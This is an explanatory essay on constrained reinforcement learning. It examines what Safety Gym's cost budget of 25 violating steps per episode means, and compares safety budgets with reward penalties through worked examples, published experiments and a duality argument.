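# Safety as a cost budget in reinforcement learning: what "25 violating steps per episode" promises

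## What "25 violating steps per episode" means

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score for what it does. Constrained reinforcement learning also counts unsafe events and limits the average count. A common limit is 25, which comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in November 2019. Each run of a task lasts 1,000 steps, and the average run may contain at most 25 steps on which the robot does something from a list of unsafe things.

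Researchers call the learner an agent. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible actions. An episode is one run of the task from start to end. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses trial and error to search for the policy with the highest expected total reward per episode.

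The safety problem arises because agents learn by trying things out. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the benchmark, gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. Early in training, the arm may move at random and could hit someone nearby. A barrier around the arm would prevent this, but a barrier may not be possible for systems that work in more varied conditions. In those cases, the safety requirement has to be part of the learning problem.

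### The constrained problem

The usual way to put it there is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym, credit the formalism to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* and describe it as the de facto standard in the field. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a probability distribution over starting states. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions and a limit for each. With a single cost function c and a limit d, the problem over an episode of T steps is:

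maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] over policies π, subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here r and c are the reward and the cost at each step, and E is the expected value when the agent follows π. The episode cost is the sum of the costs in one episode, and d is the budget. A policy is feasible if its expected episode cost is at most d. The solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward.

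Under this definition, a higher reward cannot make up for exceeding the cost limit. A policy with an expected cost of 25.1 does not qualify, however large its reward. Ray and colleagues similarly rank every trained agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, whatever their rewards.

A limit of 25 counts violating steps only if costs are added up without discounting, as in the formula above and in Ray and colleagues' work. Other papers use a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that a cost t steps into the future is multiplied by γ^t. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym, defines the sum this way. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, an agent that does something unsafe on every step for ever has a discounted cost of only 100. A limit of 25 could then permit far more than 25 violating steps, because those several hundred steps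 into an episode would hardly count. The costs reported in *Safety-Gymnasium* are evidently plain counts, however, since they reach about 944 for a simulated ant that learned to run without any constraint. So 25 can be read as a number of steps in both benchmarks, but readers who meet a cost limit in another paper should check whether it applies to a discounted sum.

### Safety Gym and the origin of 25

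Each Safety Gym environment puts one of three robots in a cluttered space and gives it one of three tasks. The Point robot moves in a plane, with one actuator for turning and another for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. The tasks are to reach a series of goal positions (Goal), press whichever button is lit (Button), or push a box to a series of positions (Push).

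The clutter comes in five kinds:

- Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot should not enter. They have no physical substance, so nothing stops it.
- Vases are small, light blocks that stand for fragile objects. The robot should neither touch nor move them.
- Pillars are fixed, rigid obstacles.
- Buttons count as unsafe in the Button task when the robot presses the wrong one.
- Gremlins are objects that move around quickly, and the robot has to stay out of their way.

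Each combination of robot and task has three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements and is used for debugging. Level 1 has some and level 2 has many, and together these two levels make up eighteen constrained environments. Whoever configures an environment also decides which elements count toward violations. In the level 1 Goal environments, for instance, the room contains a vase, but hitting it doesn't count as a violation.

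By default, the cost function for each kind of element returns 1 on a step where the unsafe interaction occurs and 0 otherwise. The software reports a separate cost for each kind and an aggregate, which is either the sum of the separate costs or a single indicator of whether any of them was above zero. Ray and colleagues used the single indicator in their experiments and placed one constraint on it. A violating step is one on which this indicator returns 1, whatever the source. A robot that touches a vase while standing in a hazard circle therefore adds 1 to its episode cost, not 2, and 25 steps in a circle count the same as 25 steps in contact with a gremlin.

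Ray and colleagues set d = 25 in all their constrained experiments, with episodes of 1,000 steps, so a policy that uses its whole budget violates on 2.5% of its steps. They give no derivation for the 25. In their general account of CMDPs, they describe a threshold as "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting that a person picks before training. The 25 was a setting for the 2019 experiments and isn't part of the Safety Gym software, which supplies the costs and leaves the limit to the system's human designer.

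Later papers kept the limit of 25 anyway. Ji and colleagues report their results under a cost limit of 25.00 and give no reason for choosing it. Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, a similar suite built on a free physics engine, kept 25 for two of his four task families, Run and Circle, although their maximum episode length varies from 250 to 1,000 steps depending on the robot. The same limit therefore permits violations on 10% of the steps for one robot and 2.5% for another. Gronauer uses 0.2 for the Gather tasks, where a robot collects apples and only occasionally touches a bomb, and 10 for most of the Reach tasks.

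Achiam, who co-created Safety Gym, also varied the cost limit in his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using 25, 50 and 200 in different Safety Gym environments. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) trains and tests each algorithm at three limits instead of one: 20, 40 and 80 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere.

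| Source | Tasks | Budget | Maximum episode length | Budget as a share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | All constrained environments | 25 | 1,000 | 2.5% |
| Gronauer | Run and Circle, Ball robot | 25 | 250 | 10% |
| Gronauer | Run and Circle, Car and Drone robots | 25 | 500 | 5% |
| Gronauer | Run and Circle, Ant robot | 25 | 1,000 | 2.5% |
| Gronauer | Gather, all robots | 0.2 | 250 to 1,000 | 0.02% to 0.08% |
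| Liu and colleagues | Goal, Button and Push | 20, 40, 80 | 1,000 | 2%, 4%, 8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Run, Ball robot | 10, 20, 40 | 100 | 10%, 20%, 40% |

Liu and colleagues use several limits because they want to know whether an algorithm can handle both strict and lenient ones. A strict limit is harder to meet when the training data contain few safe episodes and many risky ones with high rewards. Using several limits is a sensible way to test an algorithm, but it does not connect 20 or 80 to any amount of damage. The original 25 is also best read as a benchmark difficulty level.

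How hard it is to stay within a budget of 25 depends on the task. Ji and colleagues also trained agents without a constraint, on their own versions of the environments. On the level 1 Goal task, the unconstrained Point robot had an average episode cost of about 48, so meeting the budget would mean roughly halving the number of violating steps. On the level 1 Button task, the unconstrained Car robot averaged about 399, so meeting the budget would mean cutting violating steps by about 94%.

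### The requirement, word by word

**Expected** means that the constraint applies to an average over everything random in an episode. In Safety Gym, that includes the room layout, the places where new goals appear, and the policy's random choices among actions. The software draws a new layout for each episode from a continuous distribution so that an agent can't succeed by memorising one path. Liu and colleagues point out that in the Goal task a robot sometimes starts with a clear line to its goal and finishes without a single violation, which they attribute to a "lucky" start. Few violations in one episode are therefore weak evidence about the policy, and a policy can satisfy the constraint even if some of its episodes have well over 25 violating steps.

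It also follows that a policy has an expected cost only relative to a distribution of layouts and starts. A report that a policy "meets a budget of 25" is incomplete without that distribution.

The episode cost counts steps in violation, not separate incidents. A robot that drives into a hazard circle and sits there for 25 steps has an episode cost of 25, and so does a robot that clips 25 different obstacles for one step each. Most people would call the first one accident and the second 25 accidents, but both count the same under the constraint.

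The designer of a simulator decides how much time a step covers. If a robot crosses a hazard circle in one second, the crossing counts as 20 violating steps at 20 steps per second and 40 at 40 steps per second, though the robot has done the same thing. Liu and colleagues note that the Circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym have almost identical definitions but different step and episode lengths, and that several algorithms stay within the limit on one but not the other. They think the difference in time scale may be the cause.

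The budget applies **per episode**, so the count returns to zero at each reset and there is no lifetime limit. A policy that exactly meets the budget will accumulate about 25,000 violating steps over a thousand episodes and still comply. Ray and colleagues also track the cost rate of a training run, which is the number of violating steps in the whole run divided by the total number of steps. Multiplying the cost rate by the episode length gives the average episode cost over training. A run with 1,000-step episodes and a cost rate of 0.025 or less has therefore met the budget on average while the agent was still learning, which is a stronger condition than meeting it at the end.

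The constraint requires an expected cost of **at most** 25, so a policy gets no credit for staying well below the limit. Expected costs of 0, 12 and 25 are equally acceptable, and among policies that meet the limit, only reward matters. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and that the threshold marks this point. This is plausible for a limit derived from a tolerable level of risk, but less so for a number picked for a benchmark, where 12 violating steps are presumably still better than 25. Ray and colleagues partly concede this in their rules for comparing agents, which favor the lower cost rate over training when two agents both meet the constraint and earn the same reward.

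In practice, "at most 25" tends to mean "25". If unsafe behaviour earns extra reward, as it does in these environments, the best feasible policy will use the whole budget.

### A robot with two routes

For example, suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel and chooses one of two routes in each episode. The shortcut runs through a hazard zone, and taking it earns a reward of 10 but involves 60 violating steps. The detour earns 6 and involves no violating steps. The budget is 25 violating steps per episode.

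Two policies never vary their choice. "Always take the shortcut" earns 10, but its cost of 60 is far over the budget. "Always take the detour" is feasible and earns 6. If these were the only options, the robot would always take the detour and leave the whole budget unused.

It can do better by choosing at random. Let p be the probability that it takes the shortcut. Then:

expected reward = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

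expected cost = 60p

Reward rises with p, so the best policy has the largest p that the budget permits. The condition 60p ≤ 25 gives p = 25/60, or about 0.42. The expected reward is 6 + 4 × 25/60, about 7.67, and the expected cost is exactly 25. Over twelve episodes the robot will take the shortcut five times on average, for 300 violating steps in all. That averages 25 per episode, although each episode has either 60 violating steps or none.

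A constraint can make randomness useful. Without one, choosing randomly between two policies earns a weighted average of their rewards, which is never higher than the larger of the two, so an agent that only maximises reward can always use the better policy. A budget can rule that policy out and leave only one that is needlessly cautious. Choosing randomly between the over-budget policy and the cautious one can then bring the expected cost to any level between theirs, including the budget itself.

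*Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves, for a broad class of problems, that with N constraints there is an optimal policy that mixes N + 1 stationary policies, which choose actions based only on the current state. With one budget, this means a mixture of two policies, as in the example with two routes. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) applies Altman's results to problems with a fixed end and concludes that policies that use the whole history of an episode can do no better than randomised policies that use only the current state. It also concludes that the number of constraints limits how much randomisation an optimal policy needs.

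A CMDP can require a randomised policy but need not, so texts such as *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) go too far when they state as fact that the optimal policy randomises. With a budget of 60 or more, the two-route robot should always take the shortcut, and with a budget of 0 it should always take the detour. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) establishes that deterministic optimal policies also exist in a class of problems with "atomless" transitions, roughly those in which no single next state has a positive probability. Intuitively, random variation in the surroundings can replace the coin flip. If the exact position of some irrelevant object varies continuously from one episode to the next, the robot can take the shortcut whenever that position falls in a range that comes up 25 times in 60. Its policy is then a fixed rule, and the expected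 cost is still 25.

Some researchers remove the randomness before they evaluate a policy. Gronauer trains policies that add random noise to their actions, shrinks the noise over the course of training, and evaluates the result with the noise switched off. This is harmless if the policy needed the noise only to explore, but it would change the result for the two-route robot. The robot takes the shortcut with probability 0.42, so if it always chose the more likely route, it would take the detour every time and earn 6 at zero cost. With a budget of 35, the probability would have been 0.58, and the robot would take the shortcut every time, at a cost of 60.

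### A fine that adjusts itself

One can solve for p by hand with two routes, but not with a neural network and a cluttered room. The most common method then is to penalize violations and adjust the penalty during training. OpenAI explains it with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training, and if the pay per trip is high enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In the constrained version, the designer fixes the acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

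The adjustable fine is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. The algorithm trains the policy on reward minus λ times the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the budget. During training, λ rises when the cost is over budget and falls when it is under, though never below zero. Ray and colleagues built two of their baseline algorithms this way.

For the two-route robot, a fine of λ per violating step makes the shortcut worth 10 − 60λ, while the detour is worth 6. At λ = 0 the robot takes the shortcut, its 60 violating steps exceed the budget of 25, and the fine goes up. At λ = 0.1 the shortcut is worth 4, so the robot takes the detour, has no violating steps, and the fine comes down. The two routes are worth the same when 10 − 60λ = 6, which gives λ = 1/15, or about 0.067.

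That value is the expected reward gained by adding one violating step to the budget. If the budget rises from 25 to 40, the robot can take the shortcut two times in three instead of five times in twelve. Its expected reward rises from about 7.67 to about 8.67, a gain of 1 for 15 extra steps. Above a budget of 60, the value is zero because the robot already takes the shortcut every time.

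## Why some researchers prefer a budget to a penalty, and what a reviewer can read in it

The two-route robot shows why a penalty is awkward to write. Its break-even penalty was about 0.067 per violating step, so at 0.06 the robot always takes the shortcut and at 0.07 it never does. Someone who finds "0.07" in a configuration file can't tell which route the robot will take without knowing the reward for each. If the shortcut's reward later rises from 10 to 12, a penalty of 0.07 no longer keeps the robot off it, while a limit of 25 violating steps still means the same thing.

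### Separate instructions for the task and for safety

Ray and colleagues argue from this kind of case that designers should specify safety separately from the task. They start from systems safety, where engineers identify hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm, and keep the system away from them. A constraint states this requirement directly as a restriction on behaviour. With a single reward function, the designer has to turn it into a trade-off between reward for the task and a penalty for coming near a hazard.

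Designers know what level of safety they want, but not which penalty coefficient will produce it, and Ray and colleagues point out that they can't check this before training. If the coefficient is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing useful.

With a budget, a reviewer can see before training how many violating steps the designer will accept, but not how much reward the agent will have to give up to stay within that number, or whether the algorithm will manage it at all. With a penalty, the level of safety is unknown until the agent has been trained. People who prefer budgets think that when safety isn't negotiable, it's better to be uncertain about task performance than about the level of safety.

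Ray and colleagues also expect separate safety specifications to be easier to reuse. A reward for assembling widgets is little help in teaching a robot to assemble anything else, but a cost function for "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. This is a conjecture they don't test. It is more convincing for the cost function than for the budget, because the number of violating steps allowed in a one-minute job may not suit a one-hour job.

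### From a count to a rate

A budget is easier to read as a share of time. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) show in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that any budget on a hazard indicator can be written this way. They are interested in video-game characters, whose designers want to specify things like "stay out of the lava 99% of the time".

The derivation is short. The hazard indicator c_t is either 1 or 0, so its expected value at step t is the probability that step t is a violating step. The expected episode cost is therefore a sum of probabilities:

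E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] = P(c₁ = 1) + P(c₂ = 1) + … + P(c_T = 1) ≤ d

Dividing by the number of steps T gives:

(1/T) × [P(c₁ = 1) + … + P(c_T = 1)] ≤ d/T

The left side is the average of T probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. It equals the probability that a step picked at random from an episode is a violating step. With d = 25 and T = 1,000, the limit on that probability is 0.025.

Dividing the budget by the episode length T gives a fraction of steps because the cost is an indicator, equal to 1 on a violating step and 0 otherwise. A result of 0.025 therefore means 2.5% of steps for any robot and any task. If the cost measured damage instead, the same division would give average damage per step, which has no natural maximum, and a reader would need to know the unit and the typical range to judge whether 0.025 was strict.

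For discounted costs, the limit is divided by 1 + γ + γ² + … instead of T. With γ = 0.99 and long episodes, that sum is about 100, so a discounted limit of 25 becomes a rate of about a quarter, with early steps counting for more. In practice, Roy and colleagues avoid this by taking a plain average over the steps in each batch of experience.

When episodes vary in length, the rate of violating steps can change while the count stays the same. Suppose a game character spends 4 of 200 steps in lava, a rate of 2%. If it then waits on safe ground for another 200 steps, the rate falls to 1%, but the count is still 4. Safety Gym's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so a limit on the rate is equivalent to a limit on the count there.

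In Roy and colleagues' smaller environment, the character may spend at most 1% of steps in lava, 1% above the speed limit, 1% below a minimum energy level, 10% not looking at a marker and 40% off the ground. A game designer who has never trained a neural network could read this list and object that 40% is too much time off the ground. In his doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) describes the designer's job as writing a function that detects the behaviour and choosing a threshold for it. He recommends constraints as the default, but concedes that some aspects of behaviour may not fit an indicator and that training takes longer.

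### A level that people can dispute

The argument from accountability also applies to neural networks outside reinforcement learning. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a stated constraint level is a claim about the model that is true or false. An outsider can test the model against that level, and can also accept the test result but argue that the level itself is wrong. With a penalty coefficient, one can still measure how often the agent violates, but there is no stated level to compare the result with.

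The difference matters most when someone relaxes the requirement. Raising a budget from 25 to 50 visibly weakens the requirement, and whoever does so can expect to be asked why. Lowering a penalty coefficient from 0.07 to 0.06 can have a larger effect, as it did for the robot, but looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that is supposed to produce no unsafe responses. If the developers train it with a fixed penalty, it may produce a few in exchange for slightly more helpful answers, although nobody wrote down that this trade was acceptable.

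This argument applies only to non-negotiable requirements. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties can be better for preferences or for quantities with no clear threshold.

### How hard it is to find the right penalty

Not knowing which penalty produces a given safety level would hardly matter if designers could easily guess a suitable coefficient. Roy and colleagues tested this in an arena where a simulated character has to reach a goal. They wanted it to look at a marker 90% of the time, and to stay out of lava and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time each. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for each kind of violation and tried seven sizes for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. That took 7 training runs for one requirement, 49 for two and 343 for all three. Each run lasted three million steps, and they evaluated each trained agent over 1,000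 episodes.

With only the marker requirement, all seven penalties produced an agent that met it, and many of these agents also did well at reaching the goal. With the lava requirement added, two of the 49 settings were good. With all three requirements, none of the 343 settings produced an agent that met them and solved the task.

The requirements themselves explain part of this fall. Avoiding lava often interferes with walking to a goal, while looking at a marker barely interferes at all, so the second grid had a harder requirement as well as an additional one. A grid with seven values per penalty is also coarse, and the right combination for three requirements may lie between its points. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expertise or a better search method would help somewhat.

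Their budget method also needed some adjustment. Agents given one requirement at a time and trained for the same three million steps met it and learned the task. An agent given five requirements at once and trained for ten million steps met all five but didn't learn the task at all. It succeeded only after Roy and colleagues added another constraint, that it reach the goal in 99% of episodes. None of the penalty runs had that constraint or ran for ten million steps, so the comparison isn't like for like. Still, the 343 penalty runs in the grid used about a billion steps in total, roughly a hundred times as many as one of the longer budget runs, and produced nothing usable.

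Ramirez and colleagues describe a smaller search with a single coefficient. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits while using at most 50% of its connections, and penalised the share in use. They began with one very small coefficient and one large one, then repeatedly tried a value between the two that bracketed the target, stopping once they were within one percentage point of 50%. This took seven full training runs:

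| Run | Penalty coefficient | Connections in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

A reviewer can learn little from a coefficient alone. Multiplying it by about 32 between runs 1 and 3 reduced the share by 16 points, while multiplying it by only 2.4 between runs 4 and 5 reduced the share by 15 points.

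The search is weak evidence, though, that penalties take many runs to tune. The second run already met the limit with room to spare, and its accuracy on the training data was 99.97%, compared with 99.99% for the seventh. A designer who only wanted to stay under 50% could have stopped there. The other five runs were aimed at getting close to 50%, and the last one ended slightly over it.

Another of their experiments shows this more clearly, because overshooting the target lowered accuracy. They trained a simple classifier that had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of two classes. They tried 20 penalty coefficients between 0 and 100, and none came within a percentage point of 70%. The closest one that met the requirement reached 75%, with an accuracy of 74%. The adjustable fine, a Lagrange multiplier, hit the target with an accuracy of 84%. It also has a setting, which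 controls how fast the fine changes, but 15 of the 20 values they tried worked. Ramirez and colleagues note that a finer search might well have found a suitable penalty.

In the digit experiment, the researchers knew when to stop tuning the penalty because they had a target of 50%. Anyone who tunes a penalty carefully must have some such target in mind, and that target is the real requirement. The finished code contains only the tuned value, 0.221, whereas with a budget the researchers would write down the target itself.

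### What published driving penalties implied

A determined reviewer can extract some information from a penalty. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and studied ten in detail. For nine of those, they could work out how the reward function weighs collisions against progress.

Their method compares three drives. In the first, the car reaches its destination. In the second, it crashes halfway there. In the third, it stays parked. Almost everyone would rank these as success, then parked, then crash. Now suppose the choice is between staying parked and setting out on a drive that succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in the crash. At some value of p, the two options have the same expected reward:

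G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

G is the total reward for a drive. This p is the indifference point. If the car's chance of success is any higher, the reward function favours driving over staying parked. Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance. There are p/(1 − p) successful drives for every crash, and the crashed drive itself covers half the route, so:

km per collision = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × length of the route

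Suppose, with invented rewards, that a car on a 10 km route earns 10 points per kilometre, loses 100 points for a collision, and earns nothing while parked. A successful drive is worth 100 points, and a drive that ends in a crash halfway is worth 50 − 100 = −50. Driving and staying parked then score the same on average when the probability of a successful drive is p = 1/3, which means one successful drive for every two crashes, or one collision per 10 km. A penalty as large as the entire reward for a trip may look severe, but a car that crashes every 11 km would still score better than a parked one. Moving the break-even point to one collision per million kilometres would require a penalty of ten million points.

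Seven of the nine published reward functions scored the crash higher than staying parked, so no crash rate would have been bad enough for parking to score better in this comparison. The other two scored parking higher but did poorly on the indifference calculation. As a very low bar, Knox and colleagues used a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, estimating the crash rate from accident statistics and a study of alcohol and crash risk. Even under the most cautious of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for the drunk teenager would score no worse than a parked one. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by real-world standards.

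These distances are break-even points, not predictions of how often a trained car will crash. A car that drives still gets more reward if it crashes less, so training may produce one that is far safer than the break-even rate. But the calculation does show that the rewards didn't encode a standard of safety that anyone would defend in public. The researchers probably didn't want cars that drive worse than drunk teenagers. They were more likely choosing weights that made training work, since a heavy collision penalty early in training can teach the agent not to move.

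Knox and colleagues' correspondence with the researchers supports this reading. For eight papers, the researchers explained how they had arrived at their rewards, and in every case they had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described the reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers about the other nine. A reviewer with only the published paper usually could not have done the calculation.

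Regulators already use something closer to a budget. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies testing self-driving cars to report miles per disengagement, where a disengagement is any time the autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. It also requires a report on every collision, from which people calculate miles per collision. Like a budget, both figures relate a count of events to an amount of driving. Critics object that a single figure leaves out how difficult the driving was and how serious each event was or could have been, and the same objection applies to budgets.

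### One car, two specifications

The comparison below shows what a reviewer can learn from a penalty and from a budget for the same car. The penalties follow forms that Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found in self-driving research. They recommend combining a collision penalty with a shaped penalty that grows as danger approaches. Time to collision is the number of seconds until the car would hit something if nothing changed speed or direction. The coefficients and the budget are invented.

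The penalty version puts everything in the reward:

- Add 1 point for each metre of progress.
- On each step with a time to collision under 3 seconds, subtract 0.2 divided by that time.
- On a collision, subtract 50 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second.

The budget version has two parts:

- Add 1 point for each metre of progress.
- The hazard indicator returns 1 on each step with a time to collision under 3 seconds or with contact. The expected episode cost is at most 25 in 1,000 steps, at 20 steps per second.

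| A reviewer's question | Penalty version | Budget version |
|---|---|---|
| Which events count as unsafe? | Collisions and short times to collision | The same |
| How often may they happen? | Not stated | On 2.5% of steps, on average |
| Is a fast collision worse than a slow one? | Yes, by a stated amount | No, both count by the step |
| How much progress is a collision worth? | About 5 km at 10 metres per second | Not stated |
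| Does the trained car comply? | No level to compare it with | Measure its average episode cost |
| Why these numbers? | Not stated | Not stated |

The penalty version is more informative on two rows. It grades collisions by speed, which the plain indicator can't do, and it gives an exchange rate between collisions and progress. The 5 km comes from 50 × 100.5 = 5,025 points, the value of driving 5,025 metres. A reviewer who applies Knox and colleagues' reasoning to this figure will find that a car colliding every 6 km scores better than a parked one, if the smaller penalties are left out. The calculation is easy because progress is the only other term in the reward. Real driving rewards often include terms for comfort, speed limits and lane position too, and Abouelazm and colleagues note that a hand-set collision penalty is often hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of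 all the other terms.

A budget is easier to interpret than a penalty, and a careful reading shows that this one is too loose. A car that drives into an obstacle at constant speed spends the last three seconds, or 60 steps, with a time to collision under 3 seconds. An average of 25 steps per episode therefore leaves room for such a collision about every two and a half episodes. At 10 metres per second an episode covers 500 metres, so the budget permits one collision roughly every 1.2 km. The reviewer can send the budget back and ask for a separate, far smaller one for contact. The budget format didn't prevent the mistake, but it made the permitted amount visible, so a reviewer could question it.

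### What a reviewer still has to check

The number 25 is easy to review, but the indicator's code determines which steps count toward it, and a reviewer who skips the code may approve a limit on the wrong events. Episode length also matters because it determines what share of the steps 25 is. A developer could therefore relax the requirement without changing the budget by shortening the episodes or dropping fragile objects from the list of hazards. So Ramirez and colleagues' point about visible changes holds only if the reviewer tracks the whole specification.

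A reviewer should also ask how the limit was chosen. Roy and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues (2020) first trained agents without any constraint to find the typical range of costs, then based their thresholds on that range. This is a reasonable way to keep a benchmark from being trivial or impossible. But a limit set this way is relative to the behavior of an unconstrained agent, and if that agent was very dangerous, one half as dangerous may still be unacceptable. Roy and colleagues argue that rates make this preliminary run unnecessary, because a designer can choose a percentage directly. A percentage is easy to understand, but the designer still has to decide whether spending 1% of steps in lava is tolerable.

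The claim that people find budgets easier to review rests on argument and researchers' own experience. Roy writes in his thesis that he and his co-authors found constraints "much more intuitive than manually weighting the reward components", but they had designed the method and did not measure this. The evidence that people write rewards badly is stronger. Booth and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed experts designing reward functions and found that they tended to judge each step by itself, although the algorithm maximises the total over an episode. This led some of them to specify the wrong task. Apparently no one has given reviewers budgets and penalties for the same system and compared how many faults they caught. The car example above suggests that such a study could go either way, because the problem with its budget became obvious only after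 some arithmetic.

### Does a budget license harm?

One objection to a limit of 25 is that it doesn't penalize the first 25 violating steps. The two-route robot used its whole budget. A fixed penalty subtracts as much reward for the tenth violating step as for the thirtieth.

Ray and colleagues justify a budget by arguing that safety requirements have a saturation point. This is true of some requirements. If a motor is safe below a certain temperature, running it ten degrees cooler gains nothing, and slowing its work to do so would be wasteful. For collisions with people, a saturation point above zero is harder to find. Ray and colleagues also write that robots working with humans "should never cause injury to the humans while exploring".

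The argument is also hard to reconcile with the way they measure safety during training. They prefer the cost rate, which counts every violating step, to measures that count only the steps above the budget, because, they say, equal sums of costs typically mean equal risk. If so, going from 25 violating steps to 12 removes as much risk as going from 38 to 25, and the risk per step doesn't change at 25. The two positions are compatible if the risk remaining at 25 is too small to matter, but someone would have to estimate that risk, and nobody did so for Safety Gym.

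Like a budget, a penalty permits harm. It allows any number of violations as long as the agent's other rewards outweigh them, and the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined were lenient to a degree their designers had probably never noticed. A budget at least sets an explicit cap on the average, so someone who thinks 25 is too many can say so and propose 5.

This reply defends the use of a budget, but violations below the limit can still do harm. Where fewer violations are always better, a designer can keep a small penalty in the reward alongside the budget, so that each violating step lowers the reward even when the agent is under the limit. The budget then sets the maximum acceptable number of violations, and the penalty discourages the agent from using all of it.

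## Whether a well-chosen penalty could do the same job

Penalties are hard to tune, but someone who prefers them can still think budgets are unnecessary. If some penalty coefficient produces the same behaviour as a limit of 25 violating steps, the limit is only a convenient way of finding that coefficient.

This view is a case of the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004. It holds that any goal can be well described as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If so, one reward function with the right weights could express "deliver parcels and stay out of hazard zones", and a separate cost function with its own limit would add nothing. A mathematical result called duality seems to support this, because it shows that a penalty with the right coefficient reaches the same best value as a budget.

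### The right penalty gives the right value

Each policy can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its expected episode cost on the horizontal axis and its expected reward on the vertical axis. For the two-route robot, the detour is at (0, 6), the shortcut is at (60, 10), and random mixtures of the two lie on the straight line between them. With a budget of 25, the designer wants the highest point whose cost is at most 25, which is the mixture with an expected reward of about 7.67.

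A penalty coefficient λ selects a point differently. Policies with equal penalised scores lie on a line of slope λ, because each additional violating step must add λ of reward to leave the score unchanged. The best policy is where the highest such line touches the set of achievable points. The line touches the set at the detour when λ is large and at the shortcut when λ is small.

The table below uses the same score as the adjustable fine, reward − λ × (cost − 25). Subtracting the budget from the cost adds 25λ to every policy's score, so it doesn't change which policy scores highest.

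| Coefficient λ | Best policy | Expected violating steps | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always the shortcut | 60 | 10.00 |
| 0.03 | Always the shortcut | 60 | 8.95 |
| 0.06 | Always the shortcut | 60 | 7.90 |
| 4/60, about 0.067 | Any mixture | Anything from 0 to 60 | 7.67 |
| 0.08 | Always the detour | 0 | 8.00 |
| 0.10 | Always the detour | 0 | 8.50 |

In any problem of this kind, the best score is at least the highest reward achievable within the budget, because a policy within budget scores at least its own reward. For this robot, that reward is 7.67. The lowest figure in the last column is the dual value. The duality gap is the dual value minus the highest reward within the budget, and here it is zero.

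Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero far beyond this example. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The reward and the costs are bounded.
- Some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition).
- The agent can use any policy that chooses actions at random based on the current state.
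- The sums are discounted and run for ever.

The second condition excludes a budget of zero, since no policy can have fewer than zero violating steps. A penalty still works for the two-route robot at that budget, because any coefficient above 4/60 keeps it on the detour.

The result isn't obvious, because the usual theorems about convex problems don't apply. Averaging two policies' action probabilities in every state generally doesn't average their expected costs. Paternain and colleagues instead consider how often a policy takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. By an older theorem, if two sets of frequencies are achievable, so is any weighted average of them. The set of achievable points on the graph is therefore convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays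 inside it. At each point on the set's upper edge, some straight line touches the set and never passes below it, and the slope of that line is the penalty coefficient.

Safety Gym sums costs without discounting over a fixed 1,000 steps, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but a simpler argument does. An agent that tosses a coin before each episode to choose between two policies gets exactly the average of their rewards and the average of their costs.

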